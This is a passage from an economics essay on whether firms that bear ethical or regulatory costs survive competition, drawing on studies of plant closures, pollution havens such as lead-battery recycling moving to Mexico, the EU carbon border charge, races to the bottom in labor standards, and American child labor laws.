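An inefficient plant with loyal customers can be more profitable than an efficient one without them. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, express this in a simple model where a producer stays in business only if its profitability index

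φ = δ − *w*/ω

is above some cutoff. Here δ is how much more customers will pay for this producer's version of the product, *w* is the price of its inputs, and ω is how much it makes from each unit of input. The last term, *w*/ω, is therefore its cost per unit. If waste treatment adds $5 to the cost of a hide and customers will pay $5 more for clean leather, φ doesn't change and the tannery is as safe as before.

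They tested this idea on eleven products that vary little from plant to plant, including concrete, white bread, sugar, gasoline and ice. They had data on both prices and physical quantities, so they could separate a plant's efficiency from demand for its product. About 20% of plants closed within five years. Plants with demand one standard deviation higher were 5.0 percentage points less likely to close, while those with physical productivity one standard deviation higher were only 1.0 to 1.2 points less likely to.

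So a constrained firm's survival may depend more on demand for its product than on the cost of its standard. But demand in this study need not have anything to do with ethics. Foster and colleagues calculated it as the part of a plant's sales that cost and price could not explain, and they note that it may partly reflect the plant's power over its local market. A concrete plant with no competitor nearby would show high demand by this measure, and it could afford a treatment system whether or not its customers cared about it.

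### Why the comparison is too comforting

Some of the gap between strong and weak plants comes from the way economists measure it. When Syverson weighted inputs by each plant's own mix instead of the industry average, the productivity ratio between the 90th and 10th percentile plants rose from 1.9 to 2.7. A plant with unusually skilled workers can also look more productive per hour, but it pays them more, so its costs may be no lower than other plants'. Measurement can also understate the gap, because efficient plants tend to charge less and so look less efficient when economists measure output in dollars. A ratio of 1.92 in measured productivity therefore doesn't mean that the weaker plant's costs are nearly twice as high.

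The ratio also describes a single point in time, and many of the weak plants it includes will later close. Greenstone and colleagues found that 9.2% of the least productive tenth of plants in an industry closed each year, nearly three times the rate among the rest. A plant that stayed in that bottom tenth would have about an even chance of closing within seven years. Because new plants keep opening, an industry can always have weak plants even if few of them last. A further 5% disadvantage could determine whether a firm already near the bottom survives.

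Ordinary weakness is often temporary, too. According to Syverson, between 60% and 80% of a plant's productivity advantage or shortfall typically carries over to the next year. At that rate, half of a gap disappears in one to three years, although some of the apparent recovery may only be measurement error. An owner can borrow to get through a few bad years, but the cost of treating waste lasts as long as the standard does, which makes it more like the recurring tax in the 99% argument.

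A rough calculation gives a good reason not to treat a permanent ethical cost as ordinary inefficiency. A 4.8% loss is about a fifth of a standard deviation in Syverson's data. By Foster and colleagues' estimate, an ordinary productivity gap of that size should raise the chance of closing within five years by about 0.2 percentage points. Greenstone and colleagues found an increase of 0.4 points a year, which adds up to about 1.7 points over five years if a county stays on the list, or around seven times as much. The factor of seven is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different industries and the Clean Air Act made it harder for plants to expand as well as more expensive for them to operate. Most plants would still stay open at the higher closure rate, with about 81% surviving five years, compared with about 83% at the usual rate.

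### Thin margins

Expressing a cost as a percentage of sales can also mislead, because the cost comes out of profit. Greenstone and colleagues put the yearly loss at 8.8% of all manufacturing profits, which averaged $236 billion. That percentage spreads the loss across all manufacturers, most of whom didn't bear it. The regulated heavy polluters sold about $412 billion of goods a year, so they lost roughly $5 on every $100 of sales. The study doesn't report their profits separately, but the effect can be calculated for different profit margins. The last column assumes that a plant recovers about 82% of the loss through higher prices, as the concrete plants did, and ignores any customers the plant loses by raising them.

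| Profit on $100 of sales before the cost | Profit lost to a $3 cost | Profit lost to a $5 cost | Profit lost to a $5 cost, with 82% recovered through prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| $10 | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| $5 | 60% | 100% | 18% |
| $4 | 75% | more than all of it | 23% |

A firm's ability to raise prices matters as much as its margin. Concrete is too heavy to haul far, so most of a concrete plant's competitors are nearby and face the same county's rules. When their costs all go up together, they can all charge more. A firm that adopts a standard alone has less room to raise prices. The constrained tannery in the two-firm example could pass on only two thirds of its extra cost, and it lost customers by doing so. Chemicals travel further than concrete, so a regulated chemical plant probably competes with plants in cleaner counties and can't raise its prices much. That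 may be one reason its losses looked so large when economists measured them in dollars.

### Employers who pay for a prejudice

The evidence so far infers survival from costs. A more direct test would check whether firms fail sooner when their owners give up profit for something else they want. Becker's theory of discrimination predicts that prejudiced employers' firms will fail sooner, because prejudice raises their wage bill. Weber and Zulehner (2010), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, tested this on 29,935 firms that started up in Austria between 1978 and 2003. They could not observe prejudice directly, so as a proxy they used the share of women among a firm's employees at the end of its first year, relative to the industry average.

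The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share, a large difference given that half the firms in the study lasted less than 6.25 years. The pattern was stronger among firms with at least ten employees. This fits the theory, because a firm of five can easily end up nearly all male by chance, while an imbalance in a larger firm is more likely to reflect the owner's wishes.

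The cost of such a prejudice may be similar to the compliance costs above. Austrian women working full time earned about 12% less than men in 2003–2005, after allowing for differences in qualifications and type of job. If none of this gap reflected lower productivity, a firm with half the average share of women would pay about 3% more in wages than a typical new firm, close to the top of Trebbi and Zhang's range. If that cost alone shortened a firm's life by 18 months, an extra cost of a few percent would be a serious handicap for a young business.

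The cost alone may not explain why these firms closed sooner. Owners who avoid hiring women may also be worse managers in other ways. To check for this, Weber and Zulehner looked at firms that hired more men because few women in their region and industry were taking new jobs at the time. Those firms also appeared to close sooner, as they should if the cost was to blame, but most of the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. Another reason for doubt is that firms with an unusually high share of women lasted no longer than typical ones, though they should have if each woman hired saved the employer money.

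Prejudiced employers may also be less prepared for their costs than ethical ones. In Weber and Zulehner's model, new employers misjudge what their preferences will cost, and some close when they find out. Someone planning a clean tannery usually knows what the treatment plant will cost and can budget for it or decide not to open. If she does open, her firm could therefore be more likely to survive than the Austrian figures suggest, although the data would omit people who decided not to open.

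The surviving firms that began with the fewest women increased their share of women the most over the first five years, which Weber and Zulehner interpret as a response to competition. Some of the increase would be expected by chance, since a small firm that happens to start with only men is very likely to hire some women as it grows. To the extent that competition caused the increase, it weakened the owners' preference for men without closing their firms, much as a tannery might stay open by switching off its treatment plant.

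## Pollution havens: production that moves to where rules are weaker

A tannery that can't afford to treat its waste can legally stay open by tanning in a country that lets it pipe the waste into a river, then shipping the leather home. Economists call such a country a pollution haven. They call it leakage when harm that a rule prevents in one place reappears where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose a law stops a town's tanneries from dumping the waste from 100 hides a week into the river, and they send 30 of those hides to a plant abroad that doesn't treat its waste. Then 30% of the harm has leaked, though every tannery in the town may still be in business.

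### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The economist M. Scott Taylor (2004) writes in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* that researchers have sometimes confused two ideas about pollution havens. The pollution haven effect occurs when tighter rules lead a country to export fewer dirty goods or import more of them. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that when countries lower trade barriers, polluting industry will move from places with strict rules to places with weak ones.

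The hypothesis comes from a model that Taylor and Brian Copeland published in 1994, in which the world consists of a rich North and a poor South. People want a cleaner environment as they get richer, so the North has stricter rules, which make dirty goods more expensive to produce there. Once the two can trade freely, the dirtiest industries move to the South, and world pollution rises because the rules there are weaker.

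This follows only because the model leaves out every other reason for trade. Real countries also differ in machinery, skills and transport links, and those differences can outweigh differences in rules. The hypothesis is therefore true only if the pollution haven effect is strong, though a weaker effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false.

For example, suppose two countries each use 80 hides of shoe leather and 20 hides of glove leather a week. Northern tanneries make either kind for $80 a hide, plus $5 to treat the waste. Southern tanneries don't treat their waste, but their machines are older, so shoe leather costs them $90 a hide and glove leather $83. At first, each country supplies itself because there is a tariff of $12 a hide.

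Now both countries drop the tariff. The North makes all the shoe leather, because $85 is less than $90, and the South makes all the glove leather, because $83 is less than $85. Without the treatment rule, the North could have made glove leather for $80 a hide, so the rule has lost it 40 hides a week, which is a pollution haven effect. But free trade has also raised the North's total output from 100 hides to 160 and cut the South's from 100 to 40, so tanning has moved toward the strict country and fewer hides go untreated than before.

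Something like this may have happened under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which critics expected to shift polluting industry to Mexico. *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness* (Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor, 2013), a review of the evidence, reports that the agreement's tariff cuts lowered American plants' emissions of particulates, lead and toxic chemicals. The plants became cleaner, and there was no evidence that they had moved their polluting work abroad. This result comes from a single study, and the reviewers wanted more like it.

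### How a lead rule moved battery recycling to Mexico

The recycling of old car batteries is the clearest case of the pollution haven effect between a rich country and a poorer one. Recyclers recover nearly all the lead in the batteries, and in 2009 they produced about 90% of the refined lead made in the United States. Recycling gives off lead dust, which harms almost every organ and is especially dangerous to fetuses and young children.

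In January 2009 the US government cut its limit on lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) studied the effects in both countries in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

They first checked whether the rule worked in the United States by comparing air monitors near plants where lead had been above the new limit with monitors near plants that already met it. Lead near the first group fell by 0.242 micrograms relative to the second, or 44% of its earlier average of 0.549. Plants could cut lead by installing filters or enclosing dusty areas. One estimate put the combined cost for 14 plants at $9.6 million a year, and compliance was especially expensive for older plants.

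Some of the recycling moved to Mexico. American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test that did not assume a date for the break in the trend placed it between May and August 2009. Over a similar period, US output of recycled lead fell by 13%, and ten of the 15 recycling plants open in 2007 were still running at the end of 2014.

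Mexican recyclers grew at the same time. Their value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the materials they bought, rose by 62% between 2003 and 2008 and by 243% between 2008 and 2013. Other Mexican metal industries grew by an average of 78% in the first period but shrank slightly in the second, so a general boom in Mexican metals can't explain the recyclers' growth after 2008.

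Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They compared births at the same hospital in the same year, so differences between hospitals would not distort the result. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poor families, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 4.8 percentage points near the plants, from 12.8%. Across all hospitals, it rose by 2 points, from 9.5%. The researchers found no clear effect in private hospitals or other public hospitals.

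The harm also seems to have reached older children. Erin Litzow found that math scores on a national exam fell by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations after 2009 at schools within two miles of the recycling plants.

The evidence has gaps. Mexico didn't systematically measure lead in the air outside Mexico City, so nobody can check directly that it rose near the plants. The effect on birthweight is also larger than most studies of pollution have found, perhaps because lead is unusually toxic and these mothers had little access to good health care. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure how much American babies gained, which may have been substantial because the people living near the American plants were also relatively poor. The study shows that some of the harm moved, but not how large the losses in Mexico were compared with the gains in the United States.

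Trade law made the destination easier to predict, because Mexico was the only poorer country that could legally take the batteries. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty that restricts trade in hazardous waste, and it had separate agreements to export such waste only with Canada and Mexico. Mexico tightened its rules for recyclers in 2015.

### Why most studies found so little

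The battery case contradicts the World Bank's 2020 statement to governments that strict rules had not caused large relocations to countries with weaker ones. Tanaka and colleagues predicted on the policy site VoxEU that further research would find such relocation in other industries. Decades of studies supported the World Bank's view, but they might have missed the effect for several reasons.

Strict rules and dirty industry often occur together, because pollution gives a region reason to pass strict laws. If regions with many tanneries pass strict laws to clean up their rivers, a researcher who compares regions at a single date will find the most tanneries where the rules are strictest, even if each new rule drives some of them away. Most early studies made this kind of comparison, according to the literature review by Tanaka and colleagues. Later researchers followed the same places and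 industries over time, or looked for something that raised an industry's cleanup costs without otherwise affecting its trade. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, predicted an industry's costs partly from how much other industries polluted in the states where it operated. They found that higher cleanup costs in the United States led to higher net imports.

Several other American studies agree, but rising imports are weaker evidence of leakage than they may appear. *Pollution Havens* (2022) points out that these studies don't trace how much production or pollution rose abroad, or where. An importer might have switched to a foreign plant as clean as the American one. A study by Rema Hanna, which Tanaka and colleagues cite, found that the US Clean Air Act led American firms to invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries.

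Averages can also hide the industries that do move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that cleanup is a small part of total costs in most industries and has no relation to their trade. Most trade is between rich countries, where differences in the rules have less effect. The industries with the highest cleanup costs also tend to be the least able to move. A cement works, for example, has to stay near its quarry and its customers. When Ederington and colleagues looked separately at imports from developing countries, and at polluting industries that could move easily, they found that the rules did affect trade.

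A heavily regulated industry may stay where it is despite high costs because moving would cost even more. Battery recycling is unusual because cleanup is expensive and both the old batteries and the recovered lead are fairly easy to ship.

Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's review of the literature, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017), concludes that environmental rules can measurably reduce trade, jobs, productivity and the number of plants in the short run. The losses fall mainly on a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and are small compared with normal fluctuations in production.

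Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, tested this with newer methods. He used a gravity model, which predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if trade between them is costly. The only trade costs included in older versions were those between the two countries. His version also accounts for how easily each could trade with everyone else, and includes sales within each country. He applied it to 31 countries from 1990 to 2006, scoring their environmental policies with a 0-to-6 index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

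Karlsson found no effect of stricter environmental rules on trade in all goods combined. But in the five most polluting industries, a country that became 10% stricter relative to a trading partner exported 1.1% less to it. A country moving from the median gap in strictness to the 75th percentile, a 68% increase, would lose about 7.5% of those exports. The estimate was not statistically significant when he included domestic sales without also allowing for the general growth of world trade.

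He then examined nine polluting industries separately. Only iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals showed an effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the nine tests. Earlier researchers had classed all three as footloose, meaning able to relocate easily. Exports in these industries were 1.4% lower on average for each 10% of extra strictness. He found no sign of a loss in leather products, the industry that includes tanneries.

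Karlsson has another explanation for why the early studies found so little. They mostly used data from before 1990, when the effect may have been small. In his sample, international trade later grew almost twice as fast as trade within countries, and rich countries' rules became much stricter while those of Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa barely changed. If he is right, finding little effect in one decade is a poor guide to the next, because the effect grows as it becomes easier to move production and as the gap between the rules widens.

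### Whether clean production pays for itself

Porter argued in 1991 that strict rules can make firms more profitable, in which case they would have little reason to move. Under what economists call the Porter hypothesis, a rule prompts firms to look for cleaner methods, and some of those methods save enough money or improve the product enough to put the firms ahead of their unregulated rivals.

An obvious objection is that a profit-seeking firm should have adopted such methods already. Porter's defenders have two main replies. Managers may avoid a profitable change because it means more work for them while the gains go to the owners, in which case a rule forces them to act. Or each firm may avoid research because its rivals would copy the results, in which case a rule that makes every firm do some research benefits them all.

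The evidence supports only the first half of the argument. In a 2014 policy brief, Dechezleprêtre and Sato report ample evidence that environmental rules lead to more innovation in clean technology. But the innovations don't seem to raise profits enough to cover the cost of the rules, and they reached the same conclusion in their 2017 review. A tannery that spends $5 a hide on treatment and recovers chemicals worth $2 still has a cost disadvantage of $3 a hide.

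Environmental regulation may still bring a net benefit to the wider economy. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that other inventors build on clean technologies more than on the dirty ones they replace. They also cite an estimate that the health benefits of the US Clean Air Act were about a hundred times its cost in lost employment. These benefits go to other people, so they do not offset a regulated firm's costs.

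### The European Union's carbon price

The European Union has tried to make its firms pay for pollution without driving them abroad. Under its Emissions Trading System, a steelworks or cement plant must hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The EU limits the number of permits, and firms can trade them.

For years the EU protected heavy industry by giving it free permits. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne costs €80, and a mill that emits 100 tonnes gets 90 permits free. It pays €800 instead of €8,000, so its cost disadvantage against foreign mills is much smaller. It still has a reason to emit less, because each tonne it cuts leaves it €80 better off. But it is hard to decide how many permits to give away. If the mill gets 110, it can sell the spare ten and profit from a policy meant to charge it for polluting. Dechezleprêtre and Sato warn that such overcompensation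 can amount to a large subsidy for heavy industry.

The EU is replacing the free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It is meant to protect European producers from competitors in countries with lower carbon costs (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). It covers steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. Imports have incurred the charge since January 2026, but importers don't pay until the following year. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on February 1, 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, and the rules for this explicitly recognize Turkey's carbon market (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

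A carbon charge on raw steel can shift the problem to products made from steel. A European firm that makes steel brackets pays more for its steel, while a foreign competitor can use cheap steel and ship finished brackets to Europe without paying the charge. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to close part of this gap. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the charge will cover 417 more products from 2028, mostly simple steel or aluminum goods. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances, such as a price spike. Both sides still have to adopt it formally.

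Early signs from the steel market are good for European producers. Neder (2026) reports in *EU ETS amendments* that prices rose in January 2026 by €13 a tonne for flat steel and €9 for long steel, well above the increase in European mills' own carbon costs. She explains that the mills can raise prices by more than their costs have risen because the charge costs importers more than it costs them. In the two-firm example the reverse happened, and the clean tannery's rival gained from the tannery's extra cost. But one month of prices is weak evidence, and Neder's organization, Sandbag, is a campaign group that opposes giving industry more free permits. The European Commission proposed giving industry more of them in July 2026, so heavy industry may end up with more of both kinds of protection than the original plan allowed.

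Because heavy industry received so many free permits, we can learn little from its record before 2026 about how a full carbon price would affect output and jobs. Research on similar policies gives some idea. Tanaka and colleagues cite work showing that countries which took on targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, reduced their own carbon emissions but imported goods whose production had emitted more. They also cite two studies in which higher American energy prices, which affect a factory much as a carbon price does, increased net imports. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules in general reduce employment slightly, mainly in polluting industries. Jobs were more likely to move within a country than across a border, and the losses shrank over time as workers found other jobs.

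### Firms that survive by moving

A company that operates in several countries can comply with a strict rule at home and do more of its polluting work elsewhere. One study in Tanaka and colleagues' review used multinational companies' own reports of their carbon emissions in each country and found that those from countries with stricter environmental rules emitted more abroad. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if some companies were moving their most polluting work.

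A researcher who counted surviving firms would miss this shift in production. Seven firms ran the 15 American battery-recycling plants in 2007, and a firm that closed a plant could in principle have carried on in Mexico. The car-parts maker Johnson Controls had built a recycling plant there in 2004, and in 2009 it announced a new one in South Carolina. A company with plants in both countries can meet the strict limit in the United States and the weak one in Mexico, so a researcher can't tell from its survival how much of its lead it recycles under the strict limit.

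Market share can mislead in the same way. A tannery can keep its share by sending all its hides to a plant abroad that doesn't treat its waste, just as it could by switching off its treatment plant at home. To find out how much of the standard has survived, a researcher has to measure the share of the world's leather that comes from tanneries that treat their waste.

Rules that apply to a product wherever it is made are harder to escape than rules that apply only to production in one place. The American lead limit applied to the air around American plants, so it no longer applied once a battery left the country. The EU's border charge applies to steel sold in Europe wherever it was made, so a European mill gains much less by moving if it still wants European customers. It can still gain something by moving and selling elsewhere. A foreign company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can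 also send the clean steel to Europe and the dirty steel elsewhere. Europe's imports would then look cleaner even if neither mill changed how it makes steel.

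## Races to the bottom: governments that weaken rules to keep business

When tanneries leave for a country with weaker rules, the government they leave behind can accept the loss or relax its own rules to keep the rest. Economists call it a race to the bottom when governments weaken their rules, or fail to tighten them, because other governments' rules are weaker.

The term therefore applies when a government weakens its rules in response to another government's. But firms may move to a country whose rules are already weak for other reasons, such as poverty, without either government changing anything. The batteries that went to Mexico after 2009 weren't part of a race to the bottom, because Mexico didn't loosen its limit on lead to attract them.

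### A game between two governments

Suppose two neighboring countries each have tanneries worth $10 million a year to the government in taxes and jobs. Each also has a river worth $6 million a year to it if the tanneries treat their waste. A country that enforces treatment while its neighbor doesn't will lose $8 million of business. The neighbor gains only $4 million, because some of the tanneries close instead of moving. Each government's yearly payoff is then:

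| | Neighbor enforces | Neighbor relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforce** | $16 million | $8 million |
| **Relax** | $14 million | $10 million |

Each government does best to match its neighbor's choice to enforce or relax the rule. If an election in one country brings in a government that doesn't care about the river, that government relaxes the rule. The other government then follows, even though people in its country value clean water as much as before.

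The other government follows because it would lose $8 million of business to protect a river worth $6 million. If the loss falls below $6 million, the race stops. For example, a border charge on untreated leather, like the EU's charge on carbon, might cut the loss to $5 million. Enforcing the rule alone would then be worth $11 million, compared with $10 million for relaxing it. The race would also stop if voters valued the river at $9 million.

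Governments have a stronger incentive to relax the rule if tanneries can move more easily. If a country that relaxes its rule gains $7 million of business, relaxing is worth $17 million while the neighbor enforces, so both governments relax and end up with $10 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When tanneries move less easily, governments that trust each other will keep an agreement to enforce the rule without any penalty. Here each would gain $1 million by breaking the agreement, so it needs a penalty larger than that. The same reasoning could also apply to cotton mills choosing among American states with different child labor laws, or to AI developers choosing among countries.

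Governments can also pass part of a rule's cost on to foreigners, which the table leaves out. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) models countries that compete to host stages of production and set their own rules on working conditions. In the model, opening to trade makes each country richer, and richer workers want better conditions, so standards are stricter than in a closed economy. When more countries join, standards weaken if the newcomers' workers are close substitutes for a country's own and tighten if they are very different. Even where competition weakens standards, they stay stricter than the efficient level because foreign customers pay some of the cost.

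That last result depends on the assumption that employers have to offer higher wages if conditions are bad, which leads them to choose an efficient standard without any law. This assumption suits working conditions better than river pollution, because people who live downstream of a tannery have no such bargain with its owner.

### Testing whether rules respond to rules

To look for a race, researchers score each country's rules every year and estimate an equation of the form

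own score = ρ × (weighted average of other countries' scores) + other influences.

If ρ is positive, a cut elsewhere goes with a cut at home. But ρ would also be positive in a race to the top, so researchers have to check whether the scores were rising or falling. They also have to account for countries influencing each other. A common solution is to predict the other countries' scores from their own circumstances, such as which party governs them, and to use those predictions instead of the actual scores.

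Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied this method to 135 countries over 17 years and found that labor standards in one country move with those in other countries. The details here come from an earlier version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, which covered 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. Their index counts 37 kinds of violation of workers' rights to form unions, bargain and strike, but doesn't cover pay or safety. They gave larger economies more weight, on the theory that governments watch those most closely.

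In the earlier version, when all other countries cut their scores by one point, a country cut its own by 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere, 2.4 points, lowered a country's score by about 1 point, or 3.8% of the average. Because countries respond with smaller cuts than the ones they react to, each successive round of cuts is smaller. If two equal countries reacted only to each other, an initial ten-point cut by one would lead to a total cut of about twelve points in that country and about five in the other. These figures cover reactions within a year. The eventual fall would be larger because each year's standards partly carry over to the next.

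Enforcement changed more than the law did. A typical fall in enforcement elsewhere reduced a country's own enforcement by 3%. The effect on its laws was statistically significant only when the researchers weighted countries by income or openness to trade instead of size. Countries that ratified the international conventions on unions and bargaining had better laws but worse enforcement. Davies and Vadlamannati suspect that governments pass laws to look respectable and then ignore violations to attract investors. The response was strongest among countries whose standards were already low. Among countries with above-median standards, only enforcement responded to the others in the group, by 0.8%.

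The main weakness of this evidence is that standards were falling in most places at once. A shared cause, such as a debt crisis, could have lowered standards in many countries in the same year, and the equation's straight-line time trend would not capture it. The usual remedy is to compare countries only within each year, but when the researchers did that, the sign of ρ reversed. They reasonably attribute this to the way the average is calculated. It leaves out a country's own score, so in any given year a country with high standards faces a lower average abroad than a country with low standards does, which builds in a negative relation. The result still depends on how the analysis controls for time.

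Richer countries seem to have weakened the laws themselves. Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, studied employment protection rules, such as those on notice periods and severance pay. His sample was 26 OECD countries from 1985 to 2007, according to Buvelot (2017) in *The effect of import tariffs on the race to the bottom*. Olney found that countries undercut each other's rules and that weaker rules attracted more American investment, especially the kinds that can move easily. Buvelot, building on Olney's model, estimated that a 1% cut in the strictness index raised the sales of American-owned firms in a country by 0.35%, a somewhat larger effect than Olney's. Sales back to the United States, which come from plants placed in the country for its low costs, rose by about 1.3%, while sales to local customers rose by only 0.2%.

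Investment doesn't respond this way everywhere. Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, found a similar pattern across 51 countries, but mainly among the OECD's older members. Many earlier studies found no link, or more investment where labor standards were higher. Governments can also weaken rules at the same time for a shared reason. In 1994 the OECD advised its members to loosen job protection, so some of them may have been following that advice rather than copying each other.

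A race to the bottom can happen even if investors don't respond to weaker rules. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that politicians only need to believe investors will respond. In 2014 India's government began cutting regulation to climb the World Bank's *Ease of Doing Business* ranking, which tended to reward looser rules. Im and McLaren report that some commentators blamed these cuts for the workplace fires and accidents that followed.

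The strongest contrary evidence comes from Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (2022), which studied enforcement in 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and in 144 from 1994 to 2010. The paper treated countries that exported similar goods as close competitors and gave more weight to rivals that exported a lot, so China mattered more to Cambodia than Cambodia did to China. Its main test used only the years when a country's competitors had let enforcement slip, because a race to the bottom involves deteriorating standards. The country's estimated response was close to zero in both samples. The paper also found no sign of regulatory chill, in which competition stops governments from improving standards, after checking whether countries improved when their competitors did.

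Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested competition for export markets, while the earlier studies tested competition for investment, so both could be right. A government may weaken union rights to attract a factory but do nothing when a rival country's shirts get cheaper. But companies often build factories in poor countries in order to export, so a strong race for investment should have shown up at least slightly in the export results. The evidence fits a modest race, concentrated in enforcement and in countries with weak standards, better than a general collapse in standards.

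### When strict rules spread

Strict rules in one place can also lead other governments to tighten theirs. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to sell cars there. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level. A firm that already meets a strict rule has good reason to want its rivals to face the same rule. German carmakers, who already built cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe, where some of their competitors had no such experience.

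The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), in which the EU's rules spread worldwide without a treaty. In her account, the EU's market is too big for most companies to give up, and its regulators are able and willing to set strict rules. Those rules mostly protect consumers, who can't move abroad the way a factory can. Companies then apply the EU's rule everywhere if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Some also lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that domestic competitors have to follow it too.

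Whether a firm makes all its goods to a strict country's standard depends on how much it sells there and how much a second version would cost. Suppose a tannery sells 40 of its 100 hides a week in a country that limits a toxic residue in leather. Meeting the limit costs $1 a hide, and running a separate production line for the strict country would cost $80 a week. Making the other 60 hides meet the limit costs $60, so the tannery makes all its leather to the strict standard. If the strict country bought only ten hides, making the other 90 meet the limit would cost $90, and the tannery would run two lines.

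A strict EU rule can change production elsewhere if it covers imports and if producers find it hard to supply Europe separately. In 2006 the EU restricted lead in electronic goods sold in its market. Manufacturers didn't want to run separate assembly lines with and without lead, so many switched to lead-free solder worldwide. The EU also bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, including imported beef, but ranchers can easily keep two herds. American ranchers raise some untreated cattle for Europe and use hormones in the rest. The EU's 2012 ban on barren battery cages for hens applies only to farms inside the EU. Foreign producers can keep using those cages and still sell eggs in Europe, so the ban gives them no reason to change and leaves European farmers with a cost disadvantage.

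Most labor standards resemble the rule on cages, because a shirt looks the same whether or not the people who sewed it could join a union. Importing countries may still have some influence. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) found that developing countries had stronger labor laws when they exported to countries with stronger labor laws, though the link with actual practice was weaker. Together with Davies and Vadlamannati's results, this suggests that governments may follow the countries they export to when writing labor laws, but the countries they compete with when enforcing them.

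### The EU's due diligence law

A rule about production can reach further if it applies to every large company that sells in a market. The EU tried this in 2024 with the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which required large companies to look for and act on human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. It covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly sales, and foreign companies with yearly sales above that amount in the EU. A covered shoe company, for example, would have had to check whether its leather came from a tannery that piped waste into a river.

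The EU cut the law back before any company had to comply. The European Commission proposed changes in February 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a final version that December, and the EU adopted it in early 2026. The thresholds rose to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales. The EU dropped the requirement for a climate transition plan and the common rules that would have let victims sue, leaving lawsuits to national law. It also capped fines at 3% of worldwide sales, while the original law had required a maximum of at least 5%. Companies now have until July 2029 to comply.

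Supporters of the cuts argued that the law would put European companies at a disadvantage. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, listed it among the regulatory burdens on business. In May 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for scrapping it, and Macron wanted European rules aligned with those of the United States and China. Foreign governments also applied pressure. Qatar threatened to send its natural gas elsewhere, and the EU promised the United States in August 2025 that the law would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade.

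Opponents replied that the cost was small. The *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain* (2020), prepared for the Commission, estimated the extra yearly cost for large companies at under 0.01% of revenue. That figure covers the checks but not the possibly much larger cost of replacing a cheap, abusive supplier with a more expensive one. Opponents added that large foreign competitors would have faced the same duties if they sold enough in Europe, although the law could not protect European companies from them in other markets. Several large companies, including Nestlé, Unilever and Mars, had asked the Commission not to reopen the law, partly because they had already invested in complying. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman criticized the Commission for rushing the proposal without proper consultation.

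Macron's argument is close to the definition of a race to the bottom, since he wanted a weaker rule because rivals had weaker ones. But companies that expected to save money would have lobbied for the cuts whatever rules the US and China had, and nobody can tell how much each motive mattered. The EU also gave up a standard it had never enforced, and even the reduced law requires more of the largest companies than any general EU rule on supply chains did before 2024. That makes the case closer to regulatory chill than to the tannery game, where a government drops a rule that was already keeping its river clean.

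## Child labor laws in competing American states before 1941

In 1900 a cotton mill in Massachusetts could not legally hire a 12-year-old, but a mill in most southern states could hire a child of any age. Both sold cloth in the same national market, with no tariff between them. If competition drives governments into a race to the bottom, these states should have weakened their child labor laws.

### The case for national rules

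The official report of *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) summarizes the federal government's argument to the U.S. Supreme Court. The government's lawyers said that when a state proposed to limit child labor, manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in a neighboring state that had no such limit. This objection had repeatedly led legislatures to postpone child labor laws, the lawyers said, and to repeal some they had already passed. They added that a state could not solve the problem by banning child-made goods at its own border, because its mills would still have to compete with those goods in other states and abroad.

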